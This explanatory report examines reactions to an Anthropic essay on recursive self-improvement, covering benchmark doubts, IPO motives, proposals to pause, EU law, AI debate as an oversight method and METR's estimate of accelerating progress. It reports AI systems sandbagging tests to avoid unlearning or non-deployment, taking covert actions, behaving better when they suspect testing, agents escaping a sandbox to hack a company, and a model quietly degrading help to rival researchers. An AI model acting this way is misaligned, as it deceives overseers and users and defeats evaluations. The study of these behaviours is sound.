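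AI companies use models to grade answers during training, so Claude may have learned to produce work that another Claude rates highly. If so, the judge's ratings could rise faster than the quality of the work. Anthropic's check on 127 strong human choices can't rule this out.

Much of the essay's evidence doesn't depend on a Claude judge. A clock measures the speed of the training code, the weak-to-strong experiment had an answer key, and outsiders designed the public benchmarks. But the objection does apply to the 76% success rate on open-ended problems and the 64% win rate at choosing the next step, which are Anthropic's main figures on the kind of work where sceptics doubt Claude most. The company's newer CoBench test improves on them because it has known answers, but Claude also produced the ratings behind the 26% figure.

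### Language models may lack something that scaling won't supply

Marcus thinks that pure deep learning, meaning neural networks trained on ever more data, has largely stalled. He credits recent progress to harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act, and to symbolic tools, programs that follow explicit rules. He has long argued for this combination, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. He may be right about what caused the progress, but this isn't much of an objection to the essay. If Claude used a harness such as Claude Code to build its successor, AI would still have built that successor.

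Other sceptical arguments concern particular abilities. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports experts' view that AI can't yet learn "on the run". This limit would have mattered for Yudkowsky's seed AI, but the essay's version of RSI doesn't require that ability, because each generation is a newly trained model. Heusser compares AI that trains on AI output to a photocopy of a photocopy, which gets worse each time. That decline can happen, but an outside check can filter out bad output. Chen, Wang and Qu report that training on a model's own output works for code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and degrades elsewhere. Heusser's point therefore supports the objection about scores but isn't a separate barrier.

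It is harder to say whether models can have the new ideas that Marcus considers necessary, and Favaro and Clark don't claim to know. The AI researcher Jeff Clune is more confident, telling Der Spiegel (2026) that solutions exist for every obstacle to RSI and only need refining. He compared self-improving AI to image generators a decade ago, shortly before they became good. However, improvement is easier to see in generated images than in research ideas.

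AI's mathematical discoveries in autumn 2026 have made it much harder to argue that language models can't produce important new results. The discoveries are weaker evidence that models can choose good problems, because people posed most of the problems and a computer can check a proof step by step.

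## The case that the essay serves Anthropic's interests

Some critics question Anthropic's motives as well as its evidence. Favaro and Clark published their essay in the same week that Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and their figures made its main product look extremely capable. They also argued that the world should be able to slow AI development, which might benefit a company that is already ahead.

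### The stock market listing

When Anthropic published the essay, it had been moving towards an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, for at least six months. Fortune (2025) was already covering its plans on 3 December 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, which Fortune (2026) noted was higher than OpenAI's for the first time. On 1 June, three days before the essay came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

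The prospectus became public on 26 October (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic began its roadshow, the pitch a company makes to investors before listing. It aimed to raise $64 billion (Deutscher, *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*, 2026). The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). A photograph in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) shows Clark, the essay's co-author, at the opening bell.

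The three-day gap between the filing and the essay proves little. Seventeen people commented on drafts, so Favaro and Clark had clearly been working on the essay for some time, and almost anything Anthropic published in 2026 would have fallen close to some step in the listing. But the long preparation means everyone involved knew investors would read it.

### What Anthropic could gain

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes the fullest case that the essay serves Anthropic's interests. It argues that figures presented as evidence of danger also advertise Anthropic's technical lead to investors, and that a reputation for safety has long supported the company's valuation. *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, more bluntly describes Anthropic's big ideas, together with models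 "too good for public consumption", as a marketing flywheel that leads to an IPO. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", though he competes with Anthropic for the same investors.

Other critics think Anthropic wants to hold its rivals back. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation, asked whether Anthropic hoped to freeze the market while it was ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would hamper its competitors. Anthropic rejects this, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026).

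The Fudan researchers overstate what Anthropic wrote. They say the essay forecast recursive self-improvement within two years and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. The essay gives no such date, and Anthropic asked for the option to pause. It expects it would join a pause if its rivals verifiably did too.

A real pause might not be good for Anthropic, although the company could keep selling its current models without having to outspend its rivals on the next ones. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $530 billion to computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years, while its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. To meet those commitments, it needs to grow very fast, and so far it has grown by releasing better models. Investors who paid for that growth would probably hate a long pause.

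Offering to pause requires much less of Anthropic. The company gets credit for being willing to stop, but has to stop only if competitors in several countries agree to stop as well. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst whom the Fudan researchers quote, thinks such an agreement is practically impossible. If he is right, Anthropic can expect to improve its reputation without ever having to pause. The offer may still be honest, but it is weak evidence of sincerity.

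Critics can also point to Anthropic's record. In February it dropped its central pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors carried on "wouldn't actually help anyone". Five days after the essay, the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both decisions fit Anthropic's stated view that a pause by one company achieves little, but a company with no interest in pausing would also have made them.

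The Fudan researchers also point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more advanced than GPT-4. They contrast this with Anthropic's position now that it is so valuable. But Anthropic was then behind OpenAI, which had made GPT-4. The pause would have held OpenAI back while letting Anthropic catch up to GPT-4's level, so a purely self-interested Amodei had a good reason to sign.

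### The Baruch Plan

A Chinese writer who publishes as Kuaidao Qingyi compares Anthropic's proposal to an American plan from the start of the nuclear age. In Huxiu's *Anthropic万字爆火长文的三个判断，以及一个值得警惕的阳谋* (2026), the writer calls the essay a true article with a strategic purpose. The writer argues that such an article deserves more caution than a false one because readers accept its framing along with its facts.

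On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control atomic energy everywhere and inspect countries for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. This mattered most to the Soviet Union, which could expect to be outvoted. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

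Huxiu sees the same logic in Anthropic's proposal, with the leader describing an emergency and suggesting controls that would preserve its lead. It argues that only the top AI companies could afford verification and compliance, so a pause would protect them from newcomers. This part of the comparison is fair, because if every company stopped training stronger models at once, they would keep their current ranking.

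But Anthropic has nothing like the American monopoly of 1946. A freeze then would have left only the United States with the bomb, whereas a freeze in June 2026 would have left several companies with models of similar ability. Leads in AI can also disappear in months, so nobody negotiating a pause today can know who will be ahead when it starts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because of the relative quality of its models.

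The order of events differs too. Baruch wanted other countries to accept controls before the United States gave up its bombs, whereas Anthropic says it would stop at the same time as its competitors. Baruch offered more in one respect, because his plan would eventually have required the United States to give up its weapons, while Anthropic would keep Mythos and could go on selling it. Baruch also spoke for a government, whereas Anthropic can't impose its terms on OpenAI, let alone on China.

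The plan's failure matters more for Anthropic than the resemblance. Some Americans sincerely feared an arms race, but the Soviet government still had reason to see the plan as a way of keeping the Soviet Union behind. Chinese readers have drawn the same conclusion about Anthropic. A pause would need China's cooperation, so their suspicion is an obstacle even if it is unfair.

### Howard's counter-proposal

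The system card for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would quietly give less effective help to users working on frontier language models, for example on pre-training systems or chip design. This restriction looked a lot like self-interest. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which would presumably include its competitors. Willison objected that the model would silently corrupt its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic backed down after widespread outrage from researchers.

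Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, responded on 10 June by proposing that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", he wrote, and no single company would pull away from the rest. Howard wants to open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible, not to slow it. His complaint was that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start with itself.

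His proposal wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some test and company B's scores 95. B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. B now leads and can't use its new model for frontier work, but A can, and uses it to build one that scores 110. Both companies have followed the rule, and the frontier has moved by 10 points. It might even move faster than before, because every company except the leader would be working with the best model available.

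The leader could also keep improving its models with its own staff and its second-best model, since the rule covers only the best one. Or it could keep a stronger model for internal use, which would keep it out of the public ranking. Giving everyone access to a model as good at finding security flaws as Mythos Preview would also be dangerous.

Still, Howard's rule has one large advantage over a coordinated pause, because Anthropic could adopt it alone. Doing so would be a large sacrifice for the company, and therefore stronger evidence of its sincerity than an offer that depends on everyone else. Anthropic had already objected in the essay that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in front without producing the wider discussion it wants. That is a reasonable objection to Howard's rule as a way of slowing AI, but a weaker one to his concern about the balance of power, because a change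 of front-runner is part of what he wants.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's roadshow presented recursive self-improvement as an advantage over its competitors. Tom Brown, a co-founder, explained in the video that Anthropic tries to increase its "effective compute", which is the amount of hardware it has multiplied by the gains from using that hardware better:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots$$

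Each $m$ is a compute multiplier, a discovery that lets the company get the same result with less compute. In Brown's example, training a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute. With a multiplier of 4, Anthropic can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a smarter model that would previously have needed 400.

Brown said that multipliers stack. If Anthropic had a multiplier of 4 and then found another of 1.5, the total would be 6, and 100 units of compute would do the work of 600. (This works only if the two discoveries save different things. The gains from two ways of skipping the same useless training data wouldn't multiply.) On its share-offer site, Anthropic listed a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency among its third-quarter highlights, alongside revenue of $17 billion.

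According to Willison's transcript of the video, Brown then said Anthropic believes this process "can accelerate even further as we approach recursive self-improvement". He said Claude would find multipliers entirely by itself, and their number would grow "faster and faster". He also said that getting Claude to run on a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. This example would have fitted easily into the June essay, and that supports the Fudan researchers' point that the same evidence can serve as a warning and as a sales pitch.

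Anthropic cited self-improvement in June as a reason to build a way to slow AI development, and in November as a reason to buy its shares. These positions are compatible, since a technology can be both lucrative and dangerous, but they give the company conflicting incentives. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this will find it very hard to stop just short of closing the loop.

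Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the danger when addressing investors. The prospectus lists recursive self-improvement among its risks, but by his account it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. This counts against the criticism that Anthropic sells fear, because if fear attracted investors, the prospectus and the roadshow were the obvious places to use it. Anthropic seems to have emphasized capability instead, so the accusation of hype applies better to the essay's productivity figures than to its warning about losing control.

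### Whether the motive matters

The Economist found that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere and noted that they had been giving such warnings for years. Their best-known warnings from 2026 don't settle whether they are sincere, because both came after the first reports of listing plans. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described humanity as entering a dangerous rite of passage, and Axios published Clark's 60% forecast on 7 May. Anthropic's abandoned training pledge is better evidence, because it shows that the company took the danger seriously enough to bind itself, at least formally, before it weakened its rules. The worry also predates Anthropic, since Good and Yudkowsky both wrote about machines that build better machines long before the company was founded.

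Warning people also carries risks for Anthropic. On 12 June, eight days after the essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer. Nobody has shown that the essay influenced the order, but a company that describes its products as potentially uncontrollable should expect governments to intervene. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and said the government's response would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The Fudan University researchers treat this refusal as part of Anthropic's brand too. If a decision that Anthropic expected to cost it billions counts as marketing, it is hard to see what the company could do that would count against the charge.

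Sincerity doesn't fully answer the charge of self-interest, though, because people who own shares in a company can sincerely come to believe that what helps the company also helps the world. Anthropic's leaders have a strong incentive to believe this.

We also can't tell whether a claim is true from the motive behind it. When a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, doctors ask what the company left out and wait for somebody else to repeat the trial, rather than concluding that the drug fails. Outsiders can check the public benchmarks in the essay, so Anthropic's interest is a poor reason to doubt them. It is a better reason to discount Claude's 76% success rate on open-ended problems, because outsiders can't check that figure. Favaro and Clark did include some unflattering results, such as the models' 20% win rate against strong human choices. But Anthropic still decides what outsiders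 may see, as it did when it redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

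## Two responses from July and September 2026: the University of Galway computer scientists and Parmy Olson

Some critics believe Anthropic's warning but think its remedy is too weak. Two computer scientists at the University of Galway in Ireland argued this in July 2026, in a reply to Favaro and Clark's essay. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, goes further and wants Anthropic to stop work on self-improving AI altogether. She wrote *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) in mid-September, in response to a newer essay by Dario Amodei.

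### Olson's case for stopping

Amodei's essay followed a public warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement. Amodei said on television that he agreed with Coxon, and proposed that AI companies slow down their most advanced research. Olson described his essay as vague about how they would do this. Its most concrete suggestion was that outside auditors should work inside Anthropic and its rivals to check their safety practices.

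Olson thinks auditors would only postpone the problem. She argues that if Amodei really agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially anything involving agents that can create their own successors. Unlike Marcus, who accepted Anthropic's coding figures but denied that they showed any danger, Olson accepts the danger and can't see why a company that believes in it continues the research.

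Researchers say they can develop such agents safely in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the wider internet. Olson replies that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from one and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Olson thinks he tends to exaggerate, but she still finds the prospect alarming because he also admits in his essay that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. She adds that, for competitive reasons, both Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden details of how their models process information, which makes the models harder to monitor.

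None of this shows that the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. Anthropic should leave if its departure would lower the chance to 9%, but stay if less careful rivals would take its place and raise the chance to 11%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Amodei thinks Anthropic's presence helps. Olson traces his view to a Silicon Valley belief that superintelligence is inevitable, so the "good guys" must get there first. Her suspicion of this argument is reasonable, because every company in the race can make it.

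Olson offers two precedents for giving up dangerous work. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments, and some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, have agreed not to enrich uranium.

The biologists' moratorium is the better precedent, but it supports a milder measure than a permanent halt by one company. It applied to everyone in the field but covered only specified experiments, at a time when genetic engineering had almost no commercial value. It ended in February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safeguards that allowed most of the work to resume. The Emirates agreed with the United States in 2009 to give up enrichment in return for access to American nuclear technology. They had no enrichment industry to lose, whereas Anthropic would be giving up work it already does, and the only benefit Olson offers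 in return is a safer world.

Olson does argue that Anthropic could afford it. Many businesses prefer small, cheap models to the most powerful ones, and OpenAI cut the price of its smaller Luna model by 80% in July as customers looked harder at their spending. Businesses also haven't worked out how to fit existing AI into their work. She thinks much of AI's future value lies in helping them do so, and that Anthropic could be extremely valuable in the duller role of an IT provider.

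This is probably true of the technology but doubtful for Anthropic. An 80% price cut is good for customers, but it suggests how quickly a company's income per task can fall once its model is no longer special. Anthropic's computing commitments are so large that a provider of ordinary business software would struggle to pay for them. Two months after the column, the company was promoting its progress towards recursive self-improvement to investors, the opposite of what Olson recommended.

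Her proposal also needs a line between research on self-improvement and everything else, and it's hard to see where Anthropic would draw it, because self-improvement isn't a separate project that it could close. The same Claude that fixes a customer's software can fix Anthropic's training code, so a better coding model for sale is also a better tool for building the next one. Anthropic could instead forbid certain uses, for example by requiring a person to choose every large experiment. That would be a real restriction, and one company could adopt it alone, but it would fall well short of stopping research on self-improvement.

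### The Galway article

The two Galway computer scientists, one of whom is James McDermott, published their article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Stuff, a South African technology site, also ran the article, and News Arena ran it on 13 July as *Will recursive self-improvement spark AI superintelligence?* (2026).

McDermott and his colleague say language models are well suited to writing code because it is more highly structured than human language, a computer can test it, and there is plenty of it to learn from. They saw companies take up AI coding at AtlanTec, a conference that their university hosts for Ireland's technology industry. Two years ago companies there were mostly planning for it, last year they were experimenting with it, and now they use it in their normal work. The two argue that since developers make language models with code, a model can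 improve the code that makes it. They conclude that the pieces of recursive self-improvement are in place and that "we are starting to see it happen".

McDermott and his colleague know Anthropic says otherwise, and they cite its own figure of 80% of merged code as evidence against it. But the essay reserves the term for a system that builds its successor without human help, so the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic. They are describing AI R&D automation. One of the pieces is also missing, since Claude was still worse than experts at deciding what to research.

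Their other evidence is weaker. They point out that the number of AI research papers has tripled in ten years and say that most now use AI in some way, such as to design experiments or polish the prose. But language models weren't useful to researchers for much of that decade, so the models can't have caused most of the growth. Using a model to edit a paper's English also isn't an example of the model improving itself.

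They are more careful about speed. They write that each cycle of today's version takes months or years because people approve every step and training takes a long time. Anthropic's latest cycles are at the fast end of this range, with 10 to 12 weeks between recent versions of Mythos.

A company can drop human approval whenever it likes, but it can't make a training run finish sooner just by deciding to. Suppose a 12-week cycle consists of eight weeks of training and four weeks of human decisions. Without the human decisions, the cycle would take eight weeks, so the company would move 1.5 times as fast, but nobody would check the result. Competition could tempt a company to accept that even though the gain is modest.

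McDermott and his colleague say they worry about even a slow process because models have already deceived the people overseeing them.

### A model that scored low on purpose

Their example is a test from 2025. In Stuff's version of the article, OpenAI told a model that if it scored above 50% on a set of questions, it would count as too powerful and lose the task. The model answered four out of ten questions correctly, although it reliably did better outside the test, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

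The test comes from a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues described the project in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was answering chemistry questions when it came across documentation stating that a model which did too well at chemistry would not be deployed. It reasoned in writing that it wanted to be deployed and should therefore get some answers wrong.

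The Galway account is right in outline, but one transcript doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Schoen and colleagues ran o3 through 26 kinds of test and found that it took some covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), about 13% of the time. That figure is an average over many sorts of misbehaviour, in situations the researchers designed to provoke it, so it isn't the rate of sandbagging. It is even weaker evidence of how often o3 deceived ordinary users.

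An earlier experiment measured sandbagging more directly. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo gave models multiplication problems. In one version, the documentation gave the model a reason to score above 50%. In the other, a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's mathematical knowledge. Both versions used the same kind of problem, so any large gap between the scores had to come from the incentive.

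| Model | Accuracy with a reason to do well | Accuracy with a reason to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |
| o1 | 82% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did badly on the test on purpose. The evidence on the other two models is less striking. o1 still scored above the 50% threshold on average, so any attempt to stay below it was inconsistent or often failed.

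A sceptic could argue that the documentation practically told the models what to do, since models learn to pick up hints about what people want, and a note explaining that high scores are unwelcome may look like one. That is a fair doubt about the models' motives, but it matters less to a company that relies on the score, because the score is wrong either way.

Companies do rely on such scores. On CoBench, Anthropic's root-cause test, a model could avoid tighter safeguards by deliberately scoring below the company's 85% threshold. There is no sign that any Claude model has done this, but the score alone couldn't rule it out.

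OpenAI and Apollo also tried to remove the behaviour by teaching o3 rules against covert action and training it to reason about them before acting. This cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may not be real, because the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and Schoen and colleagues found that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

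### What European law already covers

After discussing the evidence on deception, McDermott and his colleague turn to what governments should do. They write that a pause works only if everyone pauses, and that earlier calls for one failed. They mention the open letter of March 2023 and Yudkowsky's suggestion that people should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky was describing how governments should enforce an international moratorium on large AI training runs, even against a country outside the agreement, but without that context his suggestion sounds like a call for vigilantes.

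They want world leaders to jointly restrict some kinds of AI research, and they want a right to inspect AI companies. They have a good reason for wanting inspections. Most rules take effect when a company releases a model, but a model that is rapidly improving itself could be out of control before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

They are wrong about current law, though, when they write that the European Union's AI Act doesn't mention the issue explicitly and is strictly concerned with people misusing AI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the dangers of automating AI research, lists the Act among the documents that treat AI building better AI as a key concern.

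The text of the Act supports Transformer. Recital 110 lists "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, including deliberate misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but a model that trains other models is very close to what Favaro and Clark describe.

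Recitals explain a law but don't impose duties. The duties are in Article 55, which requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, specifies what to look for, which the article does not. It makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and it lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible sources of that risk. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed while Meta refused.

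The Act contains a limited form of the inspections that McDermott and his colleague ask for. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Galway article.

The Act still leaves the gap that the two were worried about. It mostly regulates models that a company puts on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before release, and Recital 97 suggests that some purely internal uses also fall outside the rules. If a company kept its best model private and used it only to build the next one, lawyers could argue for years about whether the Act applied. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, addresses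 this more directly by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

McDermott and his colleague also say that China has so far concentrated on misuse. That may be true of its binding rules, but China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which is official guidance, warns that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. The main problem in both places is that few rules cover what happens inside a laboratory, even though officials have considered the danger.

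### Debate between AIs

An inspector who gets access to an AI company still has to understand what its models are doing. As part of Rinn, a new Research Ireland network, McDermott leads a project on having several AIs debate one another while a person watches. Stuff's version of the article ends by saying this kind of response is urgently needed.

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has just said. A person decides which copy was more convincing, and training rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

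This could let a person check work that would take far too long to read, such as a long calculation. Suppose one AI claims to have done 1,000 steps correctly and the other says there is a mistake. The judge asks the first AI for its result at step 500. If the second AI accepts that result, the mistake must come later, and if not, it must come earlier. They then repeat the process on the remaining half. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge only has to check that one.

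Irving and colleagues describe debate's advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one AI's argument can check answers to problems in a class called NP, where every correct answer has a short proof. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be much larger. Real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes, so the result is a reason to try debate but doesn't guarantee that it works.

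Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters with access to the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, it was correct 88.9% of the time.

Results with language have been mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write opposing arguments about difficult reading-comprehension questions, and judges who saw the arguments did no better than judges who didn't. Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges couldn't read the story being debated but the human debaters could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single expert, who might be arguing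 for the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, up from 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this result, but it was not obvious in advance.

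But those judges hadn't read the story, and the software confirmed that each quotation was real, so debate could fix a large handicap. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weak models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks that comparison gave mixed results. Somebody overseeing AI research often has all the code and data but lacks the skill to understand them, which is more like the tasks with mixed results.

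Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Christiano found a deeper problem in 2020 while running debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an argument out of so many parts that nobody can find the flaw. For example, an argument might rest on 100 plausible claims, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but if they challenge one claim at random, the judge will find it true 99 times out of 100 and side with the dishonest debater. The method of halving a calculation fails here because it needs a debater who knows where the two sides disagree.

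In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a way round this. The second debater estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. If 100 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so a long argument can look weak even when every part looks strong. The paper proves that honesty can win under this scheme if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in the estimates. The proof is about idealised debaters, and many real arguments may not meet the condition.

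For AI that builds AI, debate seems most promising in code review. One copy of Claude could defend a change to the training software while another looked for flaws, and an engineer would read only the lines they disagreed about. But because both copies share the same training, they might miss the same flaw, and the engineer would see no disagreement. It is less clear how debate would help someone decide whether a research direction is promising, because there may be nothing specific to point to until the experiment is over.

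People could also judge only a tiny fraction of the debates, since Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Irving and colleagues expected a shortage of human judges, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates itself. The debaters would then be trying to persuade another AI, and METR found in November that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

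## Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress

A company can merge a great deal of AI-written code without its models getting better any faster, though the two Galway computer scientists took the amount of such code as a sign that self-improvement had begun. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to find out whether the company's models were improving faster, and published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

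### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

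Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR worked from the company's own scores, so any error in those scores would carry over into its results.

The terms were still better than those of METR's (2026) assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September, which was also unpaid. In September, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In the autumn assessment, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could remove any non-public information.

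METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety partway through the process. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticised redactions. It is unclear which way this pressure would bias the result, because Anthropic was telling investors that it was approaching recursive self-improvement while telling the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

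### One score from many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models saturate it. METR therefore used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, the index borrows a method called item response theory, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form, the method assumes that

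$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $a$ is 1, a model should score 88% when its capability is two points above the difficulty and 12% when it is two points below.

A program searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model has to take every test. An old model that took only easy tests and a new one that took only hard tests can be placed on the same scale if other models took overlapping tests that link the two sets.

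METR then compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the error in each model's score, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how difficulty is distributed. The second omission is serious because a point on the index has no natural size. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, then 110 a year later and 129 the year after that. Progress seems to be 1.9 times as fast in the second year. But if each point above 110 represents only 0.6 times as much ability as a point below it, the second year's 19 points equal 11.4 of the earlier ones, and progress is only 1.14 times as fast. The models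 rank in the same order on both scales, so the ranking can't be used to tell which scale is right.

Under other assumptions, METR got ratios ranging from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is far above the main estimate. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

### A jump or a faster trend

A one-time jump from a very good model can be mistaken for a faster trend. For example, scores might rise by 10 points a year, jump 6 points with a single model, and then continue rising by 10 points a year. Over the first twelve months, including the jump, the gain would be 16 points, or 1.6 times the old rate. Over three years it would be 36 points instead of 30, or 1.2 times the old rate. Results from more models after the jump make it easier to tell a one-time gain from a faster trend.

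Mowshowitz thinks METR's scores for unreleased models undo the argument that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. With public models alone, he thinks, someone could still argue that. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, so models the company never released fit on the same timeline as the rest. Anthropic's own estimates had been rising as it added newer models, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for Haiku.

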